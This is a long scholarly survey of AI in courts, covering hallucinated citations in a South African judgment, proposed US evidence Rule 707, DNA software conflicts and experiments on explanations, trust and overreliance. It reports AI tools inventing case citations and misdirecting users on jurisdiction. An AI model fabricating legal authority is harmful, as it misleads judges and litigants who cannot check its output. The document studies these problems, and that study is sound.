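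Courts have begun to deal with judgments that may contain machine-written reasons. The most thorough discussion is in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a High Court of South Africa appeal between divorced parents. The father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused, and later ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that second order before three judges.

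Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers pointed out that the acting judge's ruling contained 11 faulty references. Some gave the wrong citation for a real case, and others attributed a passage to a case that did not contain it. Five paragraphs of the ruling cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". The mother's lawyers agreed about the errors, and both sides agreed that her barrister had not supplied them.

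All three judges upheld the order, but for different reasons. Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi agreeing, thought the order was correct on the facts and declined to "enter the lists about AI". The father's lawyers had accepted that the errors did not make the order void.

Judge Opperman wrote separately that the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, was an AI "hallucination", false material that a model presents as fact. But she made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI, because he had not had a chance to answer. According to Broughton's news report *South Africa* (2026), she referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

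She based her analysis on section 34 of the South African Constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing. She reasoned that for something to be law, "others must be able to find it and check it", so an invented case is not law. The father was entitled to a decision based on law that exists. She therefore applied the real cases to the facts herself and concluded that the order should stand.

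Up to this point her approach is close to Górski's. The original reasons were partly worthless, but there were good grounds for the order, and a court could state them. The case also shows that appeals can serve as a check on written reasons, as they are supposed to. The father's lawyers could look up the citations without knowing how anyone had produced them.

But Opperman also said that correct grounds would not always be enough. She drew on guidance and practice in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States to distinguish AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker. An English appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, which was acceptable because he checked the summary and took responsibility for it. She would have found a breach of section 34 in *FJL* if she could have concluded that a machine had really made the decision. A judgment must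 express the judge's own considered view. This requires faithfulness from the judge rather than the model, because the written reasons must be ones the judge actually considered and adopted.

Her view is not binding, because the majority avoided the question. Other courts have been stricter. She quotes *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, a July 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court of India said that a decision relying on invented AI material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material had no bearing on the result. Under that rule, the order keeping the children at their school would have been invalid and another judge would have had to start again. The rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but the parties suffer for the judge's mistake. Opperman's approach seems better in a case about where two children go to school.

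Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, compares the problem with his experience as a trainee lawyer, when he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's decision on the arbitrator's instructions. The losing side complained when it found out, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. The parties had agreed that the arbitrator could have an assistant, and what mattered was whether he had exercised his own judgment. Milo also mentions reports that a Quebec court set aside an arbitrator's decision in 2026 because invented citations showed that the arbitrator had in effect left the decision to an AI tool.

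The same test could apply to a judge who uses a language model, but the evidence will usually be missing. Milo and his arbitrator could both say that they had discussed the case and that the arbitrator had then revised the draft. The signs of AI use in *FJL* and in Quebec were mistakes. A better model would have cited only real cases, leaving the parties nothing to notice even if the judge had signed the draft without reading the file. Courts that take Opperman's distinction seriously could require judges to write down their provisional decision and main reasons before asking a model for a draft, and to keep that note with the drafts. An appeal court could then compare the judge's own reasons with the published ones, a comparison no one can yet make reliably for the model's reasons.

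## Could thorough testing stand in for interpretability?

If nobody can reliably check how a system reached its output, a court could check how often the output is right. Courts already do this with some witnesses and with animals. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), police searched a truck because a trained dog signalled that it smelled drugs. Nobody can fully explain how a dog recognises methamphetamine, and the US Supreme Court didn't require anyone to. It held unanimously that good results in a controlled training or certification programme can be enough to trust the dog, provided the defendant has a chance to dispute them.

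Fingerprint examiners are black boxes in much the same way, because they compare prints by eye and can't fully explain how similar two prints must be to match. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, whose correct answers the researchers knew. The examiners declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different sources and wrongly ruled out a match for 7.5% of the pairs from the same source. PCAST, a panel of scientists that advised President Obama, concluded in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that only tests like this can establish the validity of a method that depends on an examiner's judgement.

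Supporters of testing want courts to treat software the same way. Suppose an opaque tool gets 5% of cases wrong and a readable one gets 8% wrong. Over 10,000 cases, the opaque tool makes 500 mistakes and the readable one makes 800. People who can read the second tool will catch some of its mistakes, but they would have to correct 300 of them, or three in eight, to match the opaque tool, even if nobody caught any of the opaque tool's mistakes. Most litigants can't audit software, so correcting three in eight is a lot to expect.

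Testing can also find problems that are invisible in a single case. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The journalists had never seen the formula, but they compared the scores of thousands of people with what those people later did.

Coglianese and Lehr (2019) make the legal case for this position in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to explain why. They think neither requires anything close to full disclosure of an algorithm. An agency can give adequate reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic operation, so they see no general legal barrier to opaque machine learning in government.

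Sarid and Ben-Zvi's benefits applicant would object that this doesn't tell her why she lost. Coglianese and Lehr's account is much more useful to an agency defending its choice of tool than to her. But if the tool makes fewer mistakes than the official it replaced, she was less likely to lose wrongly.

Selbst and Barocas would add a written record of how the developers built the system, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. Testing needs this record because a test measures success only at the task the developers set. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a tool can score very well on tests of predicting arrests and still be a poor guide to crime. A reviewer could see from the record that the developers had chosen to predict arrests.

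### A rule of evidence about reliability

American judges have worked for more than a year on a rule that would apply this approach to AI. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must find an expert's methods reliable before a jury hears the expert's opinion. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

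The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness" (quoted in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). Such evidence would have to pass the same tests as an expert's opinion. The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department voting against.

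Comments closed on 16 February 2026. Of the 59 that arrived in time, three supported the draft outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. The Justice Department would rather have no rule, because it thinks judges can already handle AI evidence and that parties rarely offer it without an expert. Federal public defenders replied that they already see AI evidence offered without one. Nicole Owens, one of the defenders, told the committee that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that this changes once an AI tool searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom.

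The debate over opacity was mostly about who would answer for the machine. Some commenters wanted an expert in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could take the expert's place, and that AI might one day validate itself. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the draft rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing language meant for human experts. The committee rejected that idea because the same output would then face different rules depending on whether it came with an expert.

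### What the revised draft does with a black box

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to focus on "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence must show, among other things, that the evidence "is the product of reliable principles and methods". This will ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof, and in its explanatory note the committee mentions validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

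The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that the party has not shown such a system to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system, and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it makes few errors.

This is a presumption against black boxes that good test results can rebut, similar in structure to what Garrett and Rudin propose but based on different reasoning. Garrett and Rudin argue that a defendant is entitled to understand the evidence against him. The committee mainly treats an explanation as one way to prove reliability, so other proof can replace it. The committee also gives some weight to the opponent's needs, telling judges in the note to consider whether the other side received enough information about how and why the process works.

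The rest of the note reads like a specification for a good test. Judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether someone could reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system.

The draft doesn't define a low rate of error, and proving one can require thousands of tests. To be 95% confident that a program declares a false match less than once in 1,000 comparisons, a tester needs about 3,000 comparisons of samples from different people with no false matches. If the program might behave differently on blurred images, or on a group rare in its training data, the tester needs another 3,000 comparisons for each of those cases. A vendor who reports 200 perfect results has shown only that the error rate is probably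 below 1.5%.

An admitted output could still reach the jury without an expert to cross-examine. The committee recognises this and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that something is reliable just because a machine produced it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from an association of companies and civil defence lawyers, asks whether anyone could then meaningfully test the evidence at trial. The dog in *Harris* couldn't be cross-examined either, but its alert only had to justify a search, not prove guilt.

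The committee unanimously decided to study the draft further instead of publishing it again, and Furman reported the decision to its overseeing body, the Standing Committee, for the June meeting. The next step was a mini-conference with technical experts and practising lawyers at the committee's autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists for 15 October in Boston. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 was still a draft at the start of December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

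Until then, federal judges have only the existing rules. Rule 707 would do little for a defendant in Loomis's position anyway, because it generally wouldn't apply at sentencing.

### A wrong answer in one file

An error rate describes a tool's performance across many people, so it can't reveal a wrong entry on one person's form. Wexler (2017) reports in *Code of Silence* that a parole board turned down New York prisoner Glenn Rodriguez despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He studied his COMPAS form and found that an evaluator had given a wrong answer about his disciplinary record. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show how much that answer had raised his score.

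Even thorough testing doesn't help a person whose score is wrong because of a mistake in their file. Suppose one file in 100 contains a mistake that changes the result. Among 10,000 people, 100 would get the wrong score, but the tool's measured error rate would change by at most one percentage point. If the testers used real files, the published error rate already includes such mistakes, but it doesn't identify the people affected.

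This objection is decisive against a tested tool that is secret, but it has much less force against one that is merely complicated. Rodriguez had the list of answers, but he also needed his score recalculated with the wrong answer corrected, and nobody did that for him. A vendor could even change each of the roughly 130 answers one at a time and tell every prisoner which changes would alter the score. This would take a computer very little time and would show people where to look for mistakes, even if the formula were a neural network.

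Someone who can read the formula still has an advantage when answers affect the result only in combination, since 130 answers make more than 8,000 pairs to test. But a right to see the inputs and rerun the model would be enough to catch most ordinary clerical errors.

### Who runs the tests, and on what

The company that sells a system has usually also tested it. New York's highest court noticed this in *Wakefield* and admitted TrueAllele's results anyway. A vendor can get a flattering result without falsifying anything, by choosing clean samples or excluding cases in which the program gave no clear answer. A study can also validate a method that the program doesn't carry out, as the engineer who reviewed FST reported.

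PCAST wanted groups unconnected to the developers to evaluate DNA software. It also thought the published evidence supported the programs only for some mixtures, mainly those of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. A program that is valid for one stain can therefore be unproven for another.

A New York judge applied a similar idea in *People v. Hillary* (2016), a murder case. Prosecutors wanted to use a STRmix result that linked the defendant to DNA from under the 12-year-old victim's fingernails. TrueAllele's analysis had been inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the police laboratory that produced the data had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted the defendant.

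### Two validated programs, one sample

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a later federal case in which the two programs conflicted even more sharply over the same DNA evidence. STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if the defendant had *not* contributed to the sample, while TrueAllele calculated that they were between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable if he had. The two results differ by a factor of at least 29 million.

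Someone who relies on testing can answer that a court that trusted both programs' test records should believe TrueAllele. If a program's likelihood ratios are well calibrated, a person whose DNA isn't in the sample will get a ratio of a million or more at most once in a million times. A true contributor will get a result as unfavourable as STRmix's at most once in 24 times. It would therefore be much less surprising for STRmix to be wrong than for TrueAllele to be.

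But that conclusion depends on TrueAllele's ratios being accurate when they are around a million and the sample contains very little DNA. Confirming this directly would take well over a million comparisons with people known not to have contributed DNA. Computers can easily generate profiles for these people, but laboratories have to prepare suitable mixtures, and few may resemble the one in the case. The conflict is also a reason to doubt that both records extend to this sample.

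Thompson partly explained the gap by comparing the programs' results at each location on the DNA and examining how each program produced them. The programs differed in how they modelled the data, where they set the threshold between signal and noise, and how much DNA they attributed to each person. TrueAllele had also used an ad hoc procedure at some locations. A judge who knows this can ask experts which assumptions suit a sample this small.

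As with the review of FST, this worked because people had designed the method. If two neural networks disagreed, the court might have only their test records. The programs didn't need to be simple enough for a juror to understand, as long as a specialist could work out how they had reached the result.

The draft of Rule 707 has the same problem because it directs judges to look for validation in similar circumstances. Two samples can be similar in hundreds of ways, but only some of those similarities affect how the program performs. For DNA, scientists know that the amount of material and the number of contributors matter. For a neural network that reads documents, nobody may know which features of a case matter, so the tester has to sample very widely and may still miss some of them.

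### Cases with no answer key

Testing works best when someone knows the right answer. A laboratory can mix the DNA of three volunteers and check whether the software identifies them. Transcription software is just as easy to test, because a person can listen to the recording.

Risk scores are harder to test. If judges detain everyone who scores 6, nobody learns how many of those people would have committed a crime if released. Results from people who were released may not apply to those detained, since judges had reasons for treating them differently. Studies also usually use arrest as the outcome, so any bias in whom the police arrest affects the results.

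Many legal decisions have no established correct answer to test a program against. No one can calculate the error rate of a program that recommends prison sentences, because no independent fact establishes that four years was correct and five was wrong. A tester can measure how often the program agrees with past judges, but a program that copied their prejudices would score well on that measure. The quality of such decisions lies largely in the reasons for them, so someone has to read those reasons to assess it.

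Testing is useful for narrow questions, such as whether a defendant's name affects the recommended sentence or how often a drafting tool invents a case. These tests can show that a system is unfit, but not that the sentences it recommends are just.

The test also has to cover the version in use, which the studies in *Pickett* did not. With a language model, a court would need new tests each time the vendor updated the model.

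### Should criminal courts accept only readable models?

Porębski would not accept test results alone. He would exclude full black boxes, which lack any adequate explanation, from all judging, and would allow only interpretable models in criminal law.

He bases the lower tier on the parties' right to declared motives, which also let a higher court assess the decision. This is a good reason to reject a bare output as the ground for a judgment, but a weaker reason to accept the same system once someone has attached an explanation. His standard sets no requirement for accuracy, so an inaccurate system with an explanation could pass while a thoroughly tested one without an explanation would fail. Because it is hard to establish that an added explanation is adequate, the lower tier also needs a testing requirement.

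Porębski's argument for the upper tier begins with what he calls the guarantee function of criminal law, which is to protect people from abuse of state power. The accused faces an opponent with far greater resources and may lose his liberty. Speed matters less than in a civil dispute, so efficiency alone is a weaker reason for a court to use a tool. Porębski notes that Poland has broadly allowed online hearings in civil cases since 2020 but restricts them in criminal trials for similar reasons.

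He also relies on the principle *in dubio pro reo*, under which a court resolves any remaining doubt in favour of the accused. An approximate explanation leaves doubt about whether the prediction was right in a given case. He suggests that if this doubt is reasonable, flaws in the technology could in theory lead to acquittals.

The first argument is persuasive for risk scores. Readable formulas predict reoffending about as well as complicated ones, so the state loses almost no accuracy by using a formula that lets the accused see exactly how they were scored. Testing can't fully replace that transparency, because the outcome records used to check the scores are poor.

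The argument from doubt doesn't support the same line, because a readable model isn't necessarily reliable. The four-line rule list from Broward County is clear but wrong about a third of the time, while a DNA program that few people understand might be wrong far less often on a suitable sample. A court concerned about doubt should worry more about the rule list. And *in dubio pro reo* protects only the accused, whom a ban on opaque programs could hurt. If an opaque but well-tested program shows that someone else's DNA was on the weapon, a ban would keep out evidence that creates a reasonable doubt.

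Porębski is mainly concerned with tools that help judges, which arguably don't include a laboratory's DNA software. But he writes that only inherently interpretable models should be used in criminal law, and taken literally, that would exclude this software too. A more defensible rule would allow forensic evidence from either side, but only if the software had been independently tested on similar samples, the code and inputs were accessible, and each side had an expert who could examine a disputed result in detail.

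The line between criminal and civil law is also too coarse. Porębski describes civil liability as financial at most, which fits a contract dispute but not a custody case. A parent who could lose custody partly because of a risk score has at least as strong a claim to a readable formula as someone facing a fine for shoplifting.

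## Do explanations make people trust AI-assisted court decisions?

Courts that use AI will want litigants to accept the results, and many supporters of explainable AI expect explanations to achieve this. An experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin gives this view some support. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case that a court had decided with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

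| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

A rise of 1.4 points is large on a scale this short. But the midpoint is 4, so people who got an explanation were still roughly neutral about whether the process was reliable, and on average they leaned towards appealing.

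A general explanation of how the system works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the specific decision. This is a little odd, because a general explanation gives a litigant hardly anything to say about her own case, and all the theories of fair procedure that Metikoš and van Domselaar examined favour specific explanations.

### Human judges start ahead

All three groups in the Dublin study imagined a decision made with AI, so the results don't show how an explained AI decision compares with one made without AI. Two American experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) come closer to making that comparison. Participants read about John Smith, who lost in every version. In the first experiment, 1,710 people read that he had failed to get a refund for a camera, been denied bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence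 for manslaughter. In the second, 5,086 people read only the bail story.

Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. In the interpretable version, the decision-maker used a flowchart that would let anyone work out how much each factor mattered. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

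| Change in average fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable instead of not | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Interpretability raised scores for human judges as well as algorithms. In the second experiment, adding the flowchart raised the algorithm's average from about 4.06 to 4.32 and the human judge's from about 4.60 to 4.94. Interpretability therefore narrows the gap only if the algorithm has it and the human doesn't. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and a readable decision would score about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is most relevant to disputes that officials now decide without a hearing, since a defendant in a criminal court already gets one.

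Participants read that the flowchart existed but didn't see it. They gave higher ratings in response to a claim that the reasoning could be followed, which an agency could make even if it weren't true. The bail story also described the decision-maker as predicting risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". Real tools were wrong about a third of the people in the Broward County studies, so the ratings don't show what the public would think of a readable tool with an ordinary error rate.

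Despite that assurance, doubts about accuracy seem to explain much of the preference for human judges. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy and thoroughness mattered more than whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. If that is right, published test results might raise public confidence as much as explanations would.

The type of case may matter too. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not differ significantly across refund, bail and sentencing cases. But in two experiments with 1,822 people, reported in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that trust in algorithmic judges was especially low for emotionally complicated cases. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues varied the legal subject of the case, while Yalcin and colleagues varied its emotional or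 technical complexity.

### Mentioning AI can cost trust

People may react badly even when AI only assists a human judge. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, describes two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues that compared the existing process in benefits tribunals with one in which AI did some of the paperwork. In the first, with 1,186 people, 57.9% agreed that the existing process ensured fairness, but only 21.7% agreed when AI summarised the documents for the judge. In the second, with 1,242 people, 23.3% agreed for the existing process and 14.5% when AI summarised the hearing. The two drops are hard to compare because the starting figures are so far apart.

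A court cannot explain what AI did in a case without revealing that it used AI. If revealing this reduces trust more than the explanation raises it, a court that cared only about trust would do best to say nothing about the AI. The Dublin study can't show whether an explanation makes up for the loss, because it had no group whose case a judge decided without AI.

The loss doesn't appear everywhere. Sargeant also covers a survey experiment with 2,246 Kenyans, who thought a judge's decision was about equally legitimate whether a human or an AI clerk did the legal analysis. An American survey of 1,800 people found the usual preference for judges who use no AI, with the sharpest drop for judges who rely on it entirely.

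How people see human judges also affects whether they accept AI in court. Members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after German researchers told them about unequal sentencing. The same information did not have this effect on judges, who already knew about it. Someone who distrusts the local court may welcome AI whether or not it comes with an explanation.

### Specific reasons and empty ones

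"Transparency" can mean giving outsiders access to an algorithm or explaining its decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the two separately with stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation increased trust more than access did, although the effects differed between the two stories. Publishing a formula may therefore do little to increase public trust, even though a defence expert can learn much more from it than from an explanation.

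The content of an explanation matters as well. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. The decisions came either from a named official or from a fully automated system, and participants saw one of five versions. In the daycare case, a mother learns that her child has no place at a bilingual daycare centre, and the letter contains one of the following:

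- no reason at all
- a statement that the office applied the "applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision and so explains nothing
- the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home
- the criteria and a counterfactual, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away
- the criteria and the actual ground, that the centres she chose had no places left

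The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason.

| Reason given | Human official | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reference to regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the actual ground | +0.82 | +1.22 |

For automated decisions, an empty reason had only about a quarter of the effect of giving the actual ground. Specific reasons also narrowed the gap between officials and machines from almost 0.6 points to about 0.2. These were administrative decisions, not court rulings, but the results are good evidence that people are not satisfied by just any explanation.

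People were less discerning about human officials. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, participants rated the empty reason about as fair as the specific ones. Henning and Langenbach didn't test whether participants could tell a true reason from a false one. Nobody reading the daycare letter could check whether the centres were full, so a well-written false reason would presumably have seemed just as fair.

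Research outside law gives mixed results on empty explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones, and another in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared empty and useful explanations in a puzzle task. Participants were about equally satisfied with both, but those who got the useful ones scored significantly higher. A court that surveys litigants' satisfaction could easily miss the difference in usefulness.

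### Respect or information?

The Dublin researchers think explanations increase trust mainly by showing respect. The idea comes from research by Lind and Tyler, which relational theorists also rely on. On this view, a litigant who receives an explanation infers that the court takes her seriously, so she sees the process as fair and therefore trusts it. ResponseSource reports that respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

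Researchers get such a figure from a mediation analysis. They estimate how much an explanation raises people's sense of being respected, and then how much more people trust the process when they feel more respected. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that appears to pass through respect. If 61% to 72% of the 1.40-point rise in cognitive trust passed through respect, that would be about 0.9 to 1 point.

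The second step is weak because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not feelings of respect. Someone who comes to trust the process for another reason, such as thinking it accurate, may then also say it treated her respectfully. A stronger test would give some people a courteous letter with no explanation and others a curt letter with a full one.

The German results fit either account. Specific reasons may have worked because they contained more information, or because they showed that somebody, or something, had looked at the individual case, which is a form of respect.

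If explanations build trust mainly by showing respect, courts still have a good reason to give them. Chen and colleagues point to research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. But this reason, like the relational argument, gives little support for using interpretable models. Respectful explanations might also lose their effect over time, because litigants may stop taking them as a sign of respect once they learn that a computer attaches the same polite paragraphs to every ruling.

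### When fewer appeals are bad news

Trust in a system is warranted when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent would "never rely on it in a legal dispute", while another warned against blind reliance but thought AI could point out things that people had overlooked. The second attitude is closer to warranted trust because it allows that the system may be right about some things and wrong about others.

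None of the experiments on courts and public decisions described so far shows whether explanations produce warranted trust, because participants rated imaginary decisions and had no independent way to find out whether those decisions were right. This limitation matters most for the finding on appeals, since a main reason for explaining decisions is to help people contest the wrong ones.

Suppose 100 people lose cases decided with AI, 20 of them wrongly, and all 100 plan to appeal. After reading an explanation, 40 decide not to. In the best case, all 40 had received correct decisions, so they save time and legal fees, and the 20 people with wrong decisions still appeal. But if the explanation discourages people with correct and wrong decisions at the same rate, 8 of the 40 give up appeals that might have corrected wrong decisions.

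The average intention to appeal falls by the same amount in both cases, so the Dublin figures can't distinguish them. The two explanations had similar effects, which is a reason to worry about the second case, because a litigant who reads only how the AI works learns little that could help her judge whether the decision she received is wrong.

An experiment could distinguish the two cases by planting an error in half of the decisions, such as a pending charge that the litigant doesn't have. If explanations help people contest decisions, litigants who receive one should be less likely to appeal a correct decision, and more likely to appeal a wrong one, than those who don't. A court with a long backlog might welcome any explanation that reduces appeals, so it is important that someone else runs the test.

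### Wrong explanations

Experiments in other settings have tested the effect of misleading explanations. *How do I fool you?* (2019) asked 41 domain experts whether they would trust a black-box model enough to deploy it. They distrusted the model when they could see how it really worked, but misleading explanations of it persuaded people to trust it. Their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A vendor could exploit this by explaining a discriminatory model's decisions using facts that correlate with race, such as postcode, instead of race itself.

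*How do I fool you?* shows that explanations can create unwarranted trust even among people who know the field. Litigants would probably be easier to mislead, since most know less about the software and can't compare the explanation with the model.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised participants' reported trust in classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. It tested three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations lowered trust in the most accurate one. For the middle one, an unfaithful explanation reduced trust, but a faithful one made no significant difference. Participants did not trust the least accurate classifier, whichever explanation they saw.

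Participants in that study labelled the items before seeing the classifier's answers, so they had a good chance of noticing if it was nearly always wrong. Experience also seems to have helped in *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, where people estimated jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. They trusted accurate models more, and their reported trust in those models grew over time. Explanations written in a human style had no general effect on trust but did raise it for the accurate models, which is roughly what a court should want from an explanation.

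Most litigants will never see 20 cases. A defendant gets one risk score and can't find out in time for his hearing whether it correctly predicted if he would reoffend. He has to judge the tool by its explanation, its reputation and whether he likes the result.

People can misjudge an AI tool even after using it. Sargeant describes a small American study by Hagan (2024) in which 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help. Their average trust rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although the tool had invented case citations and referred people to the wrong jurisdiction. A person seeking legal help would find these mistakes hard to recognise. Seven participants treated the tool's answers as a starting point for more research, but four picked out legal details without checking them and two would have used the output directly as evidence.

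### What UK evaluations leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from people imagining a case or doing an exercise. Someone who has lost custody of a child has far more at stake than a survey participant. She might read the explanation more closely and find its weaknesses, or she might be too upset for any explanation to help. Sargeant accepts that attitude surveys reveal people's predispositions but says researchers can't use them to predict confidently how people will behave or feel in a real case.

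Sargeant looked for better evidence in the UK in a review published in July 2026. It covers administrative, civil and family justice and lists 45 AI and data tools that organisations were using or developing. Only a small minority had a publicly available evaluation. She found no study of how people were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their case in a UK justice setting.

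Most existing evaluations measure how much time the staff who operate the tools think they have saved and how satisfied they are with the output, usually on a narrow task. Sargeant concludes that fairness, comprehension, differences between groups and people's own experience of the process are still not measured enough. She also found no UK evaluation of whether human oversight of a deployed tool works, although official guidance treats that oversight as the main safeguard and the public seems to care about it a great deal.

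She gives some reasons for the gap that aren't the courts' fault. Many people with legal problems never reach a court and leave no record, randomised trials are hard to run in the justice system for practical and ethical reasons, and vendors often update their models faster than researchers can study them. She suggests adding quicker rounds of testing to full evaluations while a tool is in use.

Appeal records would be a practical place to start. In the example of 100 litigants, 20% of appeals would succeed before the court introduced explanations, assuming that appeal judges correct every wrong decision and no others. If explanations discouraged only people whose cases had been decided correctly, 60 would still appeal and 20 would win, raising the success rate to 33%. If they discouraged everyone equally, 12 of the 60 would win and the rate would stay at 20%. A tribunal could introduce explanations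 in some offices before others and compare the number of appeals and the share that succeed, without surveying people about their trust in the court.

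## Do explanations help judges and lawyers know when to rely on AI?

Unlike most litigants, a judge or lawyer may see hundreds of outputs from the same tool and has to decide each time whether to follow it. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Counting two kinds of mistake

In a hypothetical example, a judge decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a tool that is right in 70 of them. The judge then decides 100 similar cases in which the same tool also explains its advice.

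| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 74 |
| Advice with an explanation | 63 | 7 | 19 | 11 | 74 |

With the explanation, the judge rejects correct advice half as often. But overreliance, or following the tool when it is wrong, rises from 12 of the 30 wrong answers (40%) to 19 (63%). The two changes cancel out, so the judge gets 74 cases right with or without the explanation.

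To see what the explanations did, a court has to count how often the judge followed the tool when it was wrong and, separately, how often the judge rejected it when it was right, which requires knowing the right answers. If the court recorded only how often the judge followed the tool, it would see a rise from 68 cases to 82 and might call the explanations a success. Accuracy alone would lead it to conclude that they had no effect.

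How well the judge and the tool each do alone also matters. If each would get 70 cases right alone and they get 74 right together, the pair does better than either one, which researchers call complementary performance. If the tool would get 87 right alone, a combined score of 74 would mean the judge was making its results worse.

### A readable model made errors harder to spot

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

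The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four each saw a model that used either two facts about each apartment or all eight, and either showed its formula or hid it. For each apartment in the test, all four models gave the same prediction, so any difference between these groups had to come from the presentation. Participants in these groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

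People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood the model better. But they were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see a formula corrected these errors less than people who couldn't.

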